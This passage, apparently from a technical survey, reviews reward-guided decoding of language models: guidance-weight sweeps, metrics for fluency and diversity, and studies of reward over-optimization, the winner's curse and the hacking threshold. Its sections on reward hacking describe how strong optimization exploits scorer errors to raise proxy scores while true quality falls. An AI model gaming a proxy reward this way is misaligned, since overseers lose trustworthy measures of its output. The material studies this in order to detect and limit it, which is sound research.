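*Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, September 2026) compared measures of this kind with the judgement of human readers. The language model Qwen2.5-7B continued 50 passages from Wikinews and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using five decoding methods without guidance: temperature sampling, top-k, nucleus sampling, beam search and contrastive search, which penalizes tokens that resemble the earlier text. Two people rated the overall quality of these 250 texts and 50 human continuations from 1 to 5.

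The study computes diversity and coherence after every token. Diversity is the same product of 2-, 3- and 4-gram ratios that Khanov and colleagues use. Coherence here means the average log-probability of the tokens under another language model, OPT-2.7B. This average is the negative logarithm of perplexity and uses no sentence embeddings, so the result applies to perplexity, not to the coherence scores defined above.

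Each machine text has two curves. Garcés Arias measured how closely each one matched the curves of the 50 human texts using dynamic time warping, which can stretch either curve to line them up and then adds the remaining gaps. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the average human rating, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The last two columns come from a second analysis, which scored only the first 64 or 128 tokens to hold length constant.

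| Measure | Full text (250 texts) | First 64 tokens (200 texts) | First 128 tokens (115 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human diversity curves | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Diversity score at the last token | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Match with human coherence curves | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Repetition correlated with the ratings much more strongly than predictability did. Following the curve had no clear benefit over using the diversity score at the end. The difference on full texts was 0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.14. A fixed combination of perplexity, coherence and diversity had the highest correlation among the main scores, 0.61, but its lead over diversity matching was also within the margin of error.

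The human ratings were noisy. The two raters differed by at most one point on 83% of texts, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The final diversity score correlated 0.56 with one rater and 0.28 with the other. The full-text curves came from an archive that only partly documents how the values were computed, which is one reason to give weight to the second analysis. Garcés Arias also warns that the sample is small, in English and from a single model.

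The evidence is also limited for guided decoding, because none of the texts was guided. Beam search, which is prone to loops, received the lowest average rating, 2.00, compared with 2.69 for nucleus sampling and 3.26 for the human texts. A repetition measure should predict the ratings well where repetition is the main fault. But strong guidance can also produce a jumble of improbable words, and a high diversity score would be a bad sign for such text.

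The same study gives reason for caution about measures that compare whole collections of text. MAUVE, which estimates how close a set of machine texts is to a set of human ones, ranked beam search second of the five methods and nucleus sampling last, whereas the raters had ranked nucleus sampling first and beam search last. The MAUVE values are a rough guide at best because there were only 50 texts per method.

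### Drawing and comparing frontiers

A single guidance weight gives one reward and one quality figure, and the choice of weight can decide which method looks better. Researchers therefore generate responses to the same prompts at a range of weights, starting from 0. They plot each weight as a point, with loss of quality on the horizontal axis and the target score on the vertical axis, and join the points into a curve called the method's frontier. At a given loss of quality, the method whose curve shows the better score is better. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much quality the user is willing to give up.

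Four settings from Deng and Raffel's toxicity experiment show why equal weights mislead. Toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Candidates scored per token | Guidance weight | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.148 | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.146 | 18.97 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 | 0.79 |
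| 50 | 20 | 0.233 | 17.04 | 0.84 |

At a weight of 100, scoring 50 candidates appears slightly better than scoring 20, but it also gives a higher perplexity. At a perplexity of about 17, the narrower search can use a much higher weight, and it has half the toxicity of the wider search (last two rows). It also has lower diversity, so it would look less favourable on a frontier of toxicity against distinct bigrams.

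The horizontal axis can be KL divergence, perplexity or entropy, and the choice affects how methods rank. In the earlier example, the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Unguided sampling has a KL divergence of 0 and a perplexity of 1.92 under the base model. Always choosing the first token has a KL divergence of 0.36 nats and a perplexity of 1.43. Sampling is better by KL divergence but worse by perplexity, because perplexity falls whenever a method reduces variety by choosing the most probable tokens more often.

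Comparing methods at equal entropy removes this advantage, because their outputs are then equally varied. When the base model is the reference, the log of perplexity is the cross-entropy, and KL divergence is that cross-entropy minus the entropy. Readers can therefore calculate the third quantity from any paper that reports two of perplexity, entropy and KL divergence per token.

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence is natural when they aim at the tilted distribution, which has the highest average reward possible at its divergence. The comparison is less useful when one method is greedy and the other samples, because greedy selection adds a large divergence even without guidance. Perplexity under a separate model works for any method, including search methods with no explicit distribution, but it should be reported with a measure of repetition.

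### What a sound report contains

A sound evaluation reports results for guidance weights from 0 up to one at which quality clearly falls. It also reports the search width, the temperature and the range of the reward, because the effect of a given weight depends on all three. It uses the same prompts and length limit throughout and gives the length of the responses at each weight.

A complete report of results names the reference model used to compute perplexity and states whether that model received the prompt. It gives diversity at a fixed length, both within each response and pooled over all responses, and specifies the coherence formula. Averages can mislead because guided decoding can fail on only a few responses. If 99 responses have a perplexity of 12 and one has a perplexity of 1,000, the mean is about 22, which represents neither the typical responses nor the failure. The median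 together with the share of responses above a chosen perplexity limit is more informative.

The target property should be graded by a model or a group of people that had no part in the guidance or in training any baseline. Papers should report wins, draws and losses in separate columns, along with the uncertainty. For example, a win rate near 50% from 300 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Human ratings need at least two raters per text and a measure of their agreement. Papers should also include a few randomly chosen responses at each weight so that readers can see what kind of text received the scores. This matters most at high weights, where repetitive text and jumbled words can each do well on some of the measures.

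## Measured effects of raising the reward weight

Several groups published sweeps of the guidance weight in 2023 and 2024, using base models released between 2019 and 2023. These are early results on mostly small models, so a weight that worked for one of them is a poor guide to the right weight for a newer model. The shapes of the curves are more likely to hold for newer models.

### Reward and coherence on LLaMA-7B

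Khanov and colleagues ran their sweep on HH-RLHF prompts with Meta's LLaMA-7B, which they had fine-tuned for one epoch on annotators' preferred responses. At each step, the decoder chose the token with the highest guided score among the 10 or 40 most probable. Responses were at most 128 tokens long. As the reward weight w increased from 0, the average reward rose to a maximum and then fell. Coherence, the similarity between the embeddings of prompt and response, stayed close to its unguided level at w = 0.5 and w = 1 but fell when the weight was too large. Diversity was generally higher than without guidance. The number of candidates made little difference to any of the three measures.

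For their main comparisons, they used 10 candidates and w = 1.5, the setting with the highest average reward on validation data.

| Decoding method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, unguided | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| Top-k sampling, unguided | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| Nucleus sampling, unguided | 5.12 | 0.813 | 0.542 |
| Contrastive search, unguided | 5.25 | 0.824 | 0.470 |
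| Greedy, guided | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
| Sampling, guided | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |

Guidance raised the reward of greedy decoding by about 20%, while coherence fell from 0.544 to 0.526. Choosing the weight by reward had therefore set it slightly above the range in which coherence held. Guided sampling scored 0.31 points lower on reward than guided greedy decoding and 0.10 higher on diversity. Its diversity was close to that of unguided top-k sampling, so guided greedy decoding is probably less diverse because it always takes the top token, not because of the reward signal.

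The effect on coherence also depends on the base model. On LLaMA-7B without the fine-tuning, guidance raised the reward from 3.98 to 5.03 and coherence from 0.426 to 0.456. For Meta's OPT models, the selected weight was 2 instead of 1.5.

The reward model that guided decoding also graded the responses, so the only outside check is the GPT-4 comparison described earlier, which covered a single weight, w = 1.5. GPT-4's preferences did not follow the reward. Guided greedy decoding had a larger reward lead over nucleus sampling (1.76 points) than over unguided greedy decoding (1.14 points), yet it won or tied on only 55% of prompts against nucleus sampling, compared with 64% against greedy decoding. Against top-k sampling it won or tied on 54% of prompts, so GPT-4 preferred the top-k response on the other 46%. If more than about 9% of those comparisons were ties, top-k sampling won more often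 than the guided method did.

Some of the published examples at w = 1.5 already show repetition. Asked which materials to look for in a winter glove, the guided model recommended leather, then wrote seven consecutive sentences that began "They are also" and called the gloves durable three times in all. Asked how to teach addition, it wrote five consecutive sentences that began "I think the best way to". Unguided greedy decoding did worse on the glove question, replying that it did not understand. A reward model or a person could reasonably prefer the repetitive answer, but the example shows that choosing the weight with the highest reward does not guarantee fluent text.

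### Toxicity and sentiment against perplexity

Deng and Raffel graded their decoder's output with separate classifiers, which makes their sweep easier to interpret. They steered GPT-2 Large with a scorer built from GPT-2 Small and trained on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. The prompts were 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of openings that can lead language models into toxic text. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The toxicity figure is again the worst score of the 25, averaged over prompts.

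| Guidance weight | Toxicity, 20 candidates | Perplexity, 20 candidates | Toxicity, 50 candidates | Perplexity, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.54 | 0.267 | 16.86 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 13.06 | 0.183 | 17.62 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.70 | 0.146 | 18.97 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 | 0.112 | 23.63 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 19.97 | 0.099 | 32.84 |

Unguided GPT-2 Large had a toxicity of 0.384 and a perplexity of 11.31. Toxicity fell each time the reward weight was raised, but the increase in perplexity for a given reduction grew steeply. With 20 candidates, raising the weight from 10 to 100 lowered toxicity by 0.117 and added 1.16 points of perplexity. Raising it from 200 to 300 lowered toxicity by 0.015 and added 4.04 points. The reduction in toxicity per point of perplexity was therefore about 27 times smaller from 200 to 300 than from 10 to 100.

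Part of the reason is that little toxicity remained to remove. Without guidance, about 26% of prompts produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic. At a weight of 100, the share was 0.5%. Above that weight, most of the further reduction must have come from texts already below the threshold.

Scoring 50 candidates instead of 20 changed toxicity by no more than 0.002 at any weight. It added 4.3 points of perplexity at a weight of 10 and 12.9 points at 300, because a heavily weighted scorer can select the less probable tokens that the wider search includes. The share of distinct bigrams barely changed up to a weight of 100, then fell to 0.76 with 20 candidates and 0.79 with 50. Continuations of 20 tokens are too short to contain many loops, so this measure probably understates the repetition the same weights would cause in longer text.

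On sentiment, widening the search helped more. Deng and Raffel gave the model negative openings, steered it towards positive continuations and checked the results with a separate sentiment classifier. With 20 candidates, raising the weight from 10 to 60 increased the share of positive continuations from 20% to 53% and perplexity from 12.9 to 25.1. With 50 candidates, the share was already 52% at a weight of 30, also at a perplexity of about 25. Only this wider search exceeded 53%, reaching 64% at a weight of 60 and a perplexity of 39. At lower perplexities the narrower search did better, producing 44% positive continuations at a perplexity of 16.7, against 22% at 18.0 for the wider one.

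For neutral openings, a weight of 10 with 20 candidates raised the positive share from 50% to 86%, and raising the weight to 60 added only ten points. The same weight can also reduce fluency by very different amounts on different tasks. At a weight of 50 with 20 candidates, perplexity was 13.1 in the toxicity test and 21.8 in the positive-sentiment test, although both scorers return rewards between 0 and 1. Turning a complaint into praise requires less probable words than keeping a neutral sentence polite.

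Deng and Raffel repeated the toxicity test on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, at weights up to 500. The curves were almost the same for all sizes. Toxicity was between 0.185 and 0.197 at a weight of 200, and between 0.125 and 0.133 at 500. Perplexity rose from 10–13 without guidance to 29–30 at a weight of 500, and distinct bigrams fell from about 0.81 to 0.69. The effect on toxicity was much weaker than on GPT-2 Large, where a weight of 200 reduced it to 0.114. Deng and Raffel suspected the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The scorer shared its tokenizer with GPT-2 Large but not with LLaMA, so it received unfamiliar token combinations and may have returned distorted scores.

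### The same weights with a cheaper scorer

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, replaced Deng and Raffel's scorer with one that rates every possible next token in a single pass, which avoids a separate call for each candidate. The new scorer predicts a baseline score for the text so far and a small adjustment for each token. The adjustments come from a product of matrices with limited rank, which restricts the patterns of scores the model can represent. Troshin et al. trained one version to imitate the original scorer and another directly on the toxicity labels, then ran both versions and the original on GPT-2 Large with 20 candidates. Each cell gives toxicity and then perplexity.

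| Guidance weight | Original scorer | Imitation of the original | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 / 11.73 | 0.301 / 11.70 | 0.278 / 11.71 |
| 100 | 0.149 / 12.64 | 0.160 / 12.67 | 0.143 / 14.79 |
| 200 | 0.115 / 14.98 | 0.117 / 15.78 | 0.113 / 25.31 |
| 300 | 0.099 / 19.08 | 0.097 / 24.53 | 0.102 / 45.82 |

The original scorer's figures closely match those Deng and Raffel reported a year earlier, even though they come from an independent rerun with a newer version of the Perspective API. Up to a weight of 50, the three scorers produced text of nearly equal perplexity. At a weight of 300, the scorer trained on labels gave more than twice the perplexity of the original, and its text was no less toxic. It did worse still with 40 candidates, where raising the weight from 200 to 300 lowered toxicity only from 0.111 to 0.103 but raised perplexity from 39.5 to 83.4. A test at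 a modest weight would therefore have missed most of the difference between a good scorer and a poor one.

Troshin and colleagues also measured MAUVE between the guided text and the base model's unguided text, where higher values mean a closer match. At a weight of 10, all three scorers reached 0.96. At 300, MAUVE had fallen to 0.69 for the original scorer and 0.75 for its imitation. The original therefore did more damage by MAUVE but less by perplexity (19.1 against 24.5). This may be because it pushed the model towards a narrower range of predictable phrases, which would lower both perplexity and MAUVE.

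To train the scorer not to adjust unrelated tokens, Troshin and colleagues drew a random token from the vocabulary for each position in the training texts and penalized any adjustment the scorer made to it. Without this penalty, toxicity fell about as much but perplexity was somewhat higher, as one would expect if stray scores on irrelevant tokens were distorting the text.

They then moved to LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and built the scorers from TinyLlama, a small model with the same tokenizer. With Deng and Raffel's design, toxicity on the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.088 at a weight of 200, less than half of what Deng and Raffel had measured on the first LLaMA at the same weight. The scorer, the base model and the version of the grader differ between the two experiments, but the result fits their suspicion about tokenizers. Fluency also began to decline at a lower weight.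 Perplexity, now measured with a different reference model, rose from 21.8 at a weight of 10 to 27.7 at 100 and 53.7 at 300, and MAUVE fell from 0.99 to 0.65.

### Win rate against KL divergence

Mudgal and colleagues plotted their results against KL divergence instead of the raw weight, which let them compare guidance with methods that retrain the model. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method, and with two methods that learn from pairs of responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO). The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the prefix scorer was the same size.

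One experiment used reply length as the reward, on conversations from Reddit. Because length was itself the goal, any gain in reward was real, so the test could not reveal over-optimization. It could only show how much reward a method gains for a given KL divergence. At the same divergence, token-by-token guidance gave longer replies than PPO, DPO and IPO. The blockwise variant gave longer replies still, and with K = 6 samples it matched best-of-K sampling of whole responses with K = 50.

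The KL figures for the search methods are upper bounds, computed as log K − (K − 1)/K for each choice among K candidates, multiplied by the number of blocks. The bound is 2.93 nats for one choice among 50 whole responses and 0.96 for one choice among 6 blocks. Three blocks therefore have about the same total bound as best-of-50, but the model generates only 6 responses' worth of tokens instead of 50.

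Token-by-token guidance did less well on helpfulness and harmlessness. PaLM 2-L, a larger model from the same family, judged each response against one from the base model, and token-by-token guidance won little more often than the retrained baselines. Blockwise selection won substantially more often, though it did not match best-of-K. On summaries of Reddit posts, it beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-K.

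The token-level result was probably weak because a single token seldom changes the expected helpfulness of a whole response by much. The scorers' errors can then exceed the real differences between candidates, and a higher weight amplifies both. The same scorers worked well on whole blocks, which differ more and are easier to compare, so the scorers' accuracy alone cannot explain the token-level result.

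Experiments with different block sizes support this explanation. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse win rate at the same divergence, and Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-K would disappear. However, the KL bound may exaggerate the difference. If the base model is almost certain of its next few tokens, all K samples are identical and choosing among them changes nothing, but the bound still counts the full amount for that block. This happens more often with short blocks, so their true divergence is probably further below the plotted value.

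Guiding by the helpfulness score alone also made responses longer than the base model's, and part of the gain in helpfulness came with this extra length. When Mudgal and colleagues added a negative reward for length to keep responses at their original size, the win rate declined. Longer answers may be more helpful, or the scorer and the judge may both be biased towards length, and the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

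Guidance and retraining seem to count toward the same total divergence from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection with K = 8 to a model that DPO had already moved 2.5 nats from the base, and the selection added about 2.5 more. The win rate was similar to that of blockwise selection with K = 32 on the original model, where the divergence is also about 5 nats. A weight that is safe on a base model may therefore be too high on one that has already had preference training.

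All of these curves stop at the 10-nat limit that Mudgal and colleagues took from earlier work on overfitting, so they leave out the region where win rate would be most likely to decline. They show which method is more efficient at moderate strength, but not how much guidance is too much for PaLM 2.

### Higher rewards without better text

In 2025, Kanai and colleagues introduced a decoder that applies the reward weight to whole responses. It adds random noise to the penultimate layer's output at every position, generates a batch of responses and scores them with a reward model. It then shifts the average of the noise towards the noise that produced high-scoring responses, and repeats the process. Each response's influence on the shift is proportional to exp(reward/λ). Here λ is the KL coefficient, so 1/λ is the guidance weight. A second factor corrects for the shift made in earlier rounds.

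If four responses in the first round earn rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a KL coefficient of 1 gives them 35%, 28%, 21% and 16% of the influence. With a coefficient of 0.1, the best response has 88% and the next best 12%. With 0.01, the best response has essentially all of the influence.

The KL penalty, which Kanai and colleagues expect to limit reward hacking, applies only to the shift in the noise. At the end, the decoder returns the response with the highest reward from all rounds, and the KL coefficient does not weaken this selection for the proxy reward.

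The higher rewards did not reliably come with better results on other measures. In the Vicuna-7B comparison described earlier, GPT-4 preferred this method and best-of-N equally often. *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, also from 2025, likewise reports that its guided text lost some diversity and coherence on DeepSeek-7B.

### Peaks and trade-offs

Of these sweeps, only that of Khanov and colleagues has a target score that eventually falls as the weight rises, and that score is the proxy reward itself. In theory, the average reward under the tilted distribution never falls as the weight increases, but their decoder departs from the theory by committing to one token at a time and by scoring unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished responses. They suggest that a high weight may favour short-term rewards at the expense of the whole response. Past the peak, stronger guidance lowers even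 the reward it is meant to raise. A gold reward could have peaked at a lower weight, but a single GPT-4 comparison at w = 1.5 is not enough to locate that peak.

Their curve also cannot go on the same axis as those of Mudgal and colleagues, because a greedy decoder has a large KL divergence even without guidance. If the tokens it picks typically have a base probability of 0.5, a 128-token response has a divergence of 89 nats, far beyond the 10-nat limit.

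The toxicity sweeps have no peak. The target keeps improving, as measured by outside classifiers too, and the damage appears only in perplexity, diversity and MAUVE. Whether such a curve has a best weight depends on how much fluency the user will give up. The table uses Deng and Raffel's toxicity results and assumes that the user would accept one more point of perplexity for a given reduction in toxicity. It lists the weight with the best balance among the seven they tested, from 10 to 300.

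| Toxicity reduction that justifies one point of perplexity | Best weight, 20 candidates | Best weight, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 50 |

With the same model, scorer and prompts, the best weight for a user who cares little about fluency is three times the best weight for one who cares a great deal when the decoder scores 20 candidates, and four times when it scores 50. At each level of concern for fluency, the best weight is lower with 50 candidates than with 20, because perplexity rises faster as the weight increases and toxicity is no lower.

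## How strong guidance exploits errors in the scorer

Errors in the scorer can cause both the loss of fluency in the published sweeps and the peak in reward that Khanov and colleagues found. A large guidance weight favours candidates whose scores are too high, so these candidates appear far more often in guided text than in ordinary text.

### The winner's curse under a guidance weight

A candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and the guidance weight multiplies both parts:

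λ × score = λ × quality + λ × error

A candidate can therefore rank highest because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. The scorer tends to overrate the candidates chosen for their high scores, even if its errors average zero over all candidates. This is called the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions. As Khalaf and colleagues explain, the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value and so overpays.

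In the restaurant example, the scorer gave "delicious" 0.9. Suppose the word's true quality is 0, because "The waiter was delicious" makes no sense, and the other three scores are correct.

| λ | Probability of "delicious" | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
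| 40 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.21 |

Average quality peaks near λ = 8. This is the hacking threshold, beyond which quality falls although the score still rises. At λ = 8, "friendly" already has a probability of 0.87 and "rude" and "late" have little probability left, so stronger guidance mostly moves probability from "friendly" to "delicious". Quality therefore starts to fall long before "delicious" overtakes "friendly".

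Average quality under the tilted distribution changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score. Stronger guidance raises average quality while this covariance is positive and lowers it once the covariance is negative. The covariance is taken over the guided text, so a scorer that tracks quality well on ordinary text can still fail at a high weight, when the remaining candidates all score well and their scores differ mainly because of the scorer's errors.

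Random noise alone does not make quality peak and then fall as guidance gets stronger. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_q² and σ_e². Guidance then raises average quality by λσ_q² and average error by λσ_e², so a constant share of the gain in score, σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²), comes from better quality. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for quality and 0.1 for error, that share is about 4%. For quality to fall, some of the highest-scoring candidates must be worse than those just below them, as "delicious" is. Comparing more candidates makes it more likely that one has a large error.

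### Reward models applied to fragments

Errors can arise because the reward model learned from complete responses and the decoder applies it to fragments. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* proves that the resulting scores can be arbitrary and gives an extreme example, a reward model that returns 0 for every fragment and the correct reward for every finished response. This model would fit the training data perfectly, but it would give every candidate the same score until the last token, so guidance would have no effect before then at any weight. Another model that fits the data equally well could return different arbitrary numbers for different fragments, and increasing the weight would amplify those differences.

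The paper's remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on pairs of equal-length fragments and assumes that the fragment from the preferred response is better. With unlimited data, the scores of two fragments give the probability that a text beginning with one is preferred to a text beginning with the other.

The paper compared PARGS with the older method of Khanov and colleagues on summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-2 Large, using a separate reward model as the grader. Unguided top-k sampling scored −0.11, the older method 1.57 and PARGS 2.36, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. The older method's large lead over unguided sampling suggests that its fragment scores were far from arbitrary in practice. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary to the older method's in 73% of comparisons.

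The advantage was smaller on dialogue with Llama-2-7B. PARGS scored −0.88 and no earlier method that wrote a single response with a frozen model scored above −0.97, but this difference is well within the standard errors of about 0.2. In English-to-German translation, the older method lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 without guidance to 29.4, while the greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2. Each figure is uncertain by about 3.5 points, which is too much to rank the three. PARGS is also susceptible to the ranking errors that come with training on prefix comparisons.

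### Value functions outside their training data

A value function avoids the problem with fragments because it is trained to predict the reward of the finished text from a fragment. But its training texts usually come from the base model, while guided decoding applies it to texts that the base model rarely writes. In the earlier three-token example, a weight of 5 made one token 60 times as likely. If the value function has a large error on that token, the error counts 60 times as much in guided text as it did in training.

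With an exact value function, guidance at any weight could not reduce average reward below its unguided level, because no guided step lowers the average value and the value of a finished text is its reward. A fall below that level is therefore a sign of errors in the value function.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found such a decline in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to summarize Reddit posts and varied the weight for three existing scorers. One was an ordinary reward model applied to fragments, and the other two learned from the base model's own texts. Reward fell with all three once the token-level KL divergence exceeded 0.4, or 16 nats over a 40-token summary if that figure is an average per token. At a divergence of 0.8, reward was below 3.2, the unguided model's score in a separate test with beam search. The paper describes one reward model for the task,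 which both labelled the training texts and graded the summaries, so a mismatch between proxy and gold rewards cannot explain the fall.

Liu and colleagues propose iterative value refinement, which has two parts:

1. The base model writes four responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final score from every prefix.
2. The value function guides the base model at a weight of 2, and the resulting texts become new training data for the value function.

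On summaries, the refined value function reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8. On dialogue with Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 preferred responses guided by it to the base model's in 78% of comparisons, versus 65% and 68% for the two scorers trained only on the base model's texts.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from training on guided text. In tests with blockwise beam search, adding this training raised the reward from 4.25 to 4.3 on summaries and from 2.8 to 3.1 on dialogue. On summaries, sampling four responses per prompt therefore gave most of the improvement. The new training data came from a single guidance weight, so a much larger one could again produce texts that the value function has not learned from. Refinement also leaves the reward model's mistakes in place, because the value function learns to predict the reward model's score.

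### Rewards that omit fluency

A scorer can also measure its target accurately and still lead to bad text, because the target leaves out other qualities, such as fluency. A toxicity classifier, for example, can correctly score a garbled sentence as harmless. In Deng and Raffel's toxicity sweep, separate graders confirmed that toxicity fell even at the weights where perplexity nearly tripled. More training data would not fix this, since the classifier's scores are already correct.

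In such a system, only the base model's log-probability penalizes unnatural wording, and its relative influence shrinks as the guidance weight rises. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that a very large KL divergence can produce incoherent text with high reward.

Scoring the finished texts with both the guiding reward model and an independent judge helps to identify the source of a failure. If the reward model's score falls as the guidance weight rises, the likely cause is that the model scores partial texts inaccurately or that the token-level rule does not account for later guidance. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the judge's falls, the reward itself is wrong or incomplete.

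### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how gold reward changes as optimization of a proxy continues. A fixed reward model took the place of human annotators and supplied the gold reward, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences were the proxies. They tested best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning and found that gold reward depends on the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL:

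best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The base model's gold reward is set to zero. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of its training data. The α term gives the initial gain, and the β term gives the loss from over-optimization. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that d. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to best-of-148, and the gain is gone at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

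The tilted distribution helps to explain the square root. For small λ, its KL divergence is about λ²/2 times the variance of the proxy, while the gain in gold reward is λ times the covariance of proxy and gold. Eliminating λ gives

gain in gold reward ≈ √2 × ρ × σ_gold × √KL

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold on the base model's text, and σ_gold is the standard deviation of the gold reward. Early gains therefore depend only on how well the proxy tracks quality on ordinary text. The later decline depends on the proxy's behaviour on rare text, which ordinary accuracy tests seldom cover.

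Gao and colleagues found that larger base models gained less from optimization, but their gold reward peaked at about the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimize. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. If guided decoding behaves the same way, a lower λ helps only by stopping optimization earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence.

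*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4 win rates as the gold reward. The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic function of KL divergence. A correction for response length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

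None of these experiments used token-by-token guidance, so α and β for a guided decoder are unknown. Users also cannot predict the peak from the size of the preference dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied this size but did not derive an explicit law for it.

### A theory of the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues try to explain why such curves rise and then fall. They consider a decoding method with one parameter θ, such as the n of best-of-n, and assume that raising θ increases both the proxy reward and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if the average true reward is lower beyond some value of θ than at that value. The largest such value is the hacking threshold.

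One analysis replaces each response's proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's responses, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 for the base model. The true reward then becomes a function of u. Under best-of-n, the selected response's percentile has density n × u^(n−1), which concentrates near u = 1 as n grows.

Theorem 1 of Khalaf and colleagues has two conditions. The ratio of the density at a higher θ to the density at a lower θ must increase with u, and so must the rate at which the log-density changes with θ. Best-of-n and the tilted distribution meet both. Under these conditions, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as θ rises or reverses direction exactly once. This allows four regimes, which they identify from the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the proxy ranking.

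| Regime | True reward at the bottom of the ranking | True reward at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rising or flat | rising or flat |
| Reward hacking | rising | falling |
| Reward "grokking" (decline, then improvement) | falling | rising |
| Immediate decline | falling or flat | falling or flat |

Despite its title, the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" allows the true reward to improve steadily. If the proxy ranks all responses correctly, its errors never matter. Hacking occurs only if the true reward falls as the proxy approaches its maximum.

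The theorem is also too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which lies between 0 and 1. It rises until the 77th percentile, dips until about the 97th and recovers at the very top. Best-of-n then gives an average of

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

The average true reward is 0.42 at n = 1, rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26 and climbs to 0.92 at n = 1,000. It changes direction twice, although the theorem allows at most one change and the slopes at both ends imply steady improvement. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with θ. A narrower claim still holds for best-of-n and the tilted distribution. If the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking, its average changes direction at most once as n or λ rises.

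The test at the bottom of the ranking is also unreliable for real settings, because it describes what happens as n approaches 0, whereas a user starts from n = 1. If the true reward rises to a peak at the 10th percentile and then falls steadily to zero, its average drops at once, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2, even though the table predicts hacking.

Applying the theory to token-by-token guidance needs further argument. At a single position, the guided distribution is a tilted distribution over tokens, so the narrower claim covers the choice of one token. Over a whole text, however, the normalizing constant at each step depends on both λ and the text so far. The proof needs a fixed ranking of responses along which a higher λ always moves probability upwards, and such a ranking may not exist in this case. The definition also assumes that the proxy reward keeps rising with the parameter,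 but it did not in the sweep by Khanov and colleagues.

### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the hacking threshold from base-model responses that have both a proxy and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then reweights the same responses to calculate how fast the average true reward would change at each setting. A standard root-finding method locates the setting where that rate is zero. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). For this method, the rate is zero when the average covariance between true reward and proxy score among the drawn responses is zero.

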